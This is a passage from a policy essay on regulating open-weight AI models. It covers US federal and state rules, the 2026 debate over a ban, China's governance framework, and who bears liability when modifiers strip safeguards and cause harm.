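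### The federal position in the United States

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and act if the risks grew. President Biden had ordered the report in an executive order on AI that President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

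No general federal law has since required developers to test a model before publishing its weights. The government has stronger tools against closed models. In June 2026, its export-control order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Eclipse Foundation's *We All Depend on Open Source* notes that the order had no exemption for allies and that the company switched off access within hours. A similar order against a published model could stop an American company from distributing it, but existing copies would keep running.

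The main federal arrangement for the largest developers is voluntary. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor could usefully examine how a company decides to publish weights, because that decision is its last point of control over them. The six companies do not include the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The accord also does not by itself give an injured customer grounds to sue.

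### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each.

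The Act has no exemption for open weights, and making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. Its incident-reporting rules also fit open weights poorly. One reportable category is unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. This may not cover someone who removes the safeguards from a model released under a permissive licence, because the licence permits modification. Another category is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An injury to one customer's lungs falls far below that threshold.

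New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027.

### The summer 2026 dispute over a ban

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made open weights a national security issue in Washington, because the Chinese model came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese companies it accused of copying American models by distillation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, parts of the administration leaned against open weights but did not explicitly ask for a full ban.

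Technology companies responded with the letter in defence of open weights. OpenAI and Google were not among the first 25 signatories, but Axios counted both as signatories by July 27. OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising because five days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position against open-model advocates. The article also reported a warning from David Sacks, an administration adviser, that safety rules could amount to regulatory capture, in which leading companies use regulation to keep competitors out.

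The letter argues that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. It also defends distillation, which the signatories describe as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft. This defense surprised the software developer Simon Willison.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that a ban on use by American businesses would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. Such a ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition.

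Anthropic proposed three other measures:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stopping smuggling
- deterring distillation on an industrial scale
- requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones

Amodei also rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence takes years. Amodei wants tests to settle such questions and says they would work only if they were global and included China.

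The argument against a ban on business use is convincing. The testing proposal is harder to judge, because its effect depends on what the tests measure and what happens to models that fail. If testers remove the safeguards from open-weight models but test closed models with their filters in place, a closed model could pass while an equally capable open one fails. This difference in treatment might be right on safety grounds, for the reasons that favour a stricter threshold for published weights, but for open models near the frontier it could work much like a ban. All three measures would also burden Anthropic's competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but thinks restrictions may favour large companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. It wants rules to depend more on capability, risk and enforceable controls than on whether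 a model is open.

### Limits on Chinese models in government work

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended a narrower restriction, which would bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also recommended building up American open models. They reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting the Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and good. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes the chairs' concern that these models are a security risk and would take years to remove later. The recommendations do not bind companies unless Congress or an agency acts on them.

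A procurement limit is easier to enforce than a general ban, because contractors have signed agreements and could lose business. It could reduce the danger of a hidden backdoor in a government system. It would not stop criminals from using private copies, and it could deprive defenders of a useful tool. A contractor that needed an open-weight model during a break-in, as Hugging Face did, would have to find an American one as capable as GLM-5.2.

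A contractor would also need to know where its models came from. A derivative with an American name may be built on a Chinese model, so the limit would depend on the same imperfect records and ancestry tests used in other efforts to trace derivatives.

### China's guidance on open models

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026. The committee wants separate responsibilities for developers, service providers and users. The framework also covers the weaknesses of closed and open models. A single company designs a closed model's safety mechanisms, and outsiders cannot easily check them. When a model is open, people can remove, weaken or bypass its safety mechanisms, and nobody can repair every copy.

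The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already found the 2025 version of the framework much more focused on open-source models than the first. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 recommends that open-source developers and communities work together on rules for disclosing risks, clear lists of prohibited uses, and security obligations that prevent misuse. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, 2026), a report on the new version by China's national radio, says that companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal, though withdrawal is another duty that assumes the company still controls the product.

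The Framework is not binding law. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick regulators can use when supervising companies. The interviewer notes that it also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models. A Chinese company has good reason to follow guidance its regulator may apply, so the Framework probably has more effect than its legal status suggests. It has much less influence over a modifier in another country.

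China's 2023 measures for generative AI services are binding. *Beyond the Binary* reports that they apply to both open and closed models, but concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. If the hardware shops were in China, the measures would apply mainly to whoever offered the assistant to the public.

Stricter rules for open models remain possible in China. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

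### Who pays the injured customer

The Commission says its Guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a company can comply with the AI Act and still lose a lawsuit. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, once member states write it into national law. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects, even if no one proves the manufacturer was at fault. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer.

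In the EU, the customer's best claim would therefore probably be against the software company. The developer could argue that the defect did not exist when it published the model. It might also rely on the Directive's exclusion for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is debatable whether that exclusion protects a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service.

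China's Supreme People's Court requires proof of fault before holding a provider of software-based generative AI liable for harm, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The court's official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the greater the duty of care its developers and providers owe relative to its users.

In the United States, the legal duties of developers, modifiers and users depend largely on state law. A California statute in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another developer, modifier or user was to blame.

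### Whether the modifier's act breaks the chain

The case for making the developer pay rests on foreseeability. Developers know that modifiers weaken safeguards both by accident and on purpose, because researchers have repeatedly published evidence of both. Someone who can foresee a harm and prevent it at reasonable cost should normally do so. American courts sometimes express this as a comparison, in which a person is careless if

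B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

Warning modifiers to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning was an easy precaution the developer could take against the customer's accident. If the developer gave a clear warning and the software company ignored it, most of the fault seems to lie with the software company. The developer has a weaker defence if it gave no warning.

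A developer's liability is harder to decide when the misuse is deliberate. Suppose someone removes a model's safeguards and a criminal uses the modified model to attack a hospital. A warning would not have prevented the attack, and more refusal training would have done very little. The developer might have prevented it by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, delaying the release or keeping the weights private. A court would therefore have to decide whether publishing the model was itself careless.

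The developer would answer that the modifier and the criminal each made a free choice, that it had no contract with either and that it could not have stopped them. Courts often accept that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between an earlier act and the harm. They make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier act careless, as when a warehouse guard leaves the door open and thieves walk in. Both arguments therefore depend on how dangerous the model was and what the developer knew about it. A worst-case evaluation would be important evidence, because it could protect a developer that found little danger and badly damage the defense of one that found a lot and released the model anyway.

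The hospital would also have to show that the release made a difference. Each developer of a similar model can make the marginal-risk argument that the criminal would otherwise have used a rival's model. The hospital may also be unable to prove which model the criminal used.

### How each rule would affect release

A developer receives only part of the benefit from an open release. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a release is worth $20 million to the developer and $300 million to everyone else, and that the expected harm is $50 million. A developer liable for all the harm would keep the weights private, although the public would gain far more than it lost. If the release were instead worth only $30 million to everyone else and the expected harm were $100 million, a developer with no liability would publish, although the release would do more harm than good.

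Full liability would probably hurt universities and small companies most, because they cannot insure against a huge claim. It might also deter them less than expected in the worst cases, since a company with $5 million cannot pay a $1 billion judgment. Some open releases might move to countries where foreign judgments are hard to enforce, because developers there would have less to fear.

Making only the modifier liable would preserve open release and give companies a reason to test their changes. Courts could enforce that liability against the hardware shops' supplier, which has an address and perhaps insurance, but not against a pseudonymous modifier whom nobody can find. Such modifiers are the most likely to remove a model's safeguards on purpose.

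Legislators have tried to divide responsibility between developers and modifiers. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* describes US states considering who should be liable for downstream changes. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care over derivatives as well. That duty would have passed to a modifier who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning with a very large amount of computing power. Like the EU's one-third test, this threshold would have left the original developer responsible when someone removed safeguards cheaply, but under SB 1047 the developer could have been sued over the result.

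A narrower rule could make developers liable only if they skipped defined steps, such as testing a version with its safeguards removed, publishing the known limits and warning modifiers. This would reward careful testing without exposing developers to unpredictable liability for every release. But if the developer had taken those steps and the criminal could not be found, the hospital would have nobody to sue and would bear the loss unless insurance or a public fund covered it.
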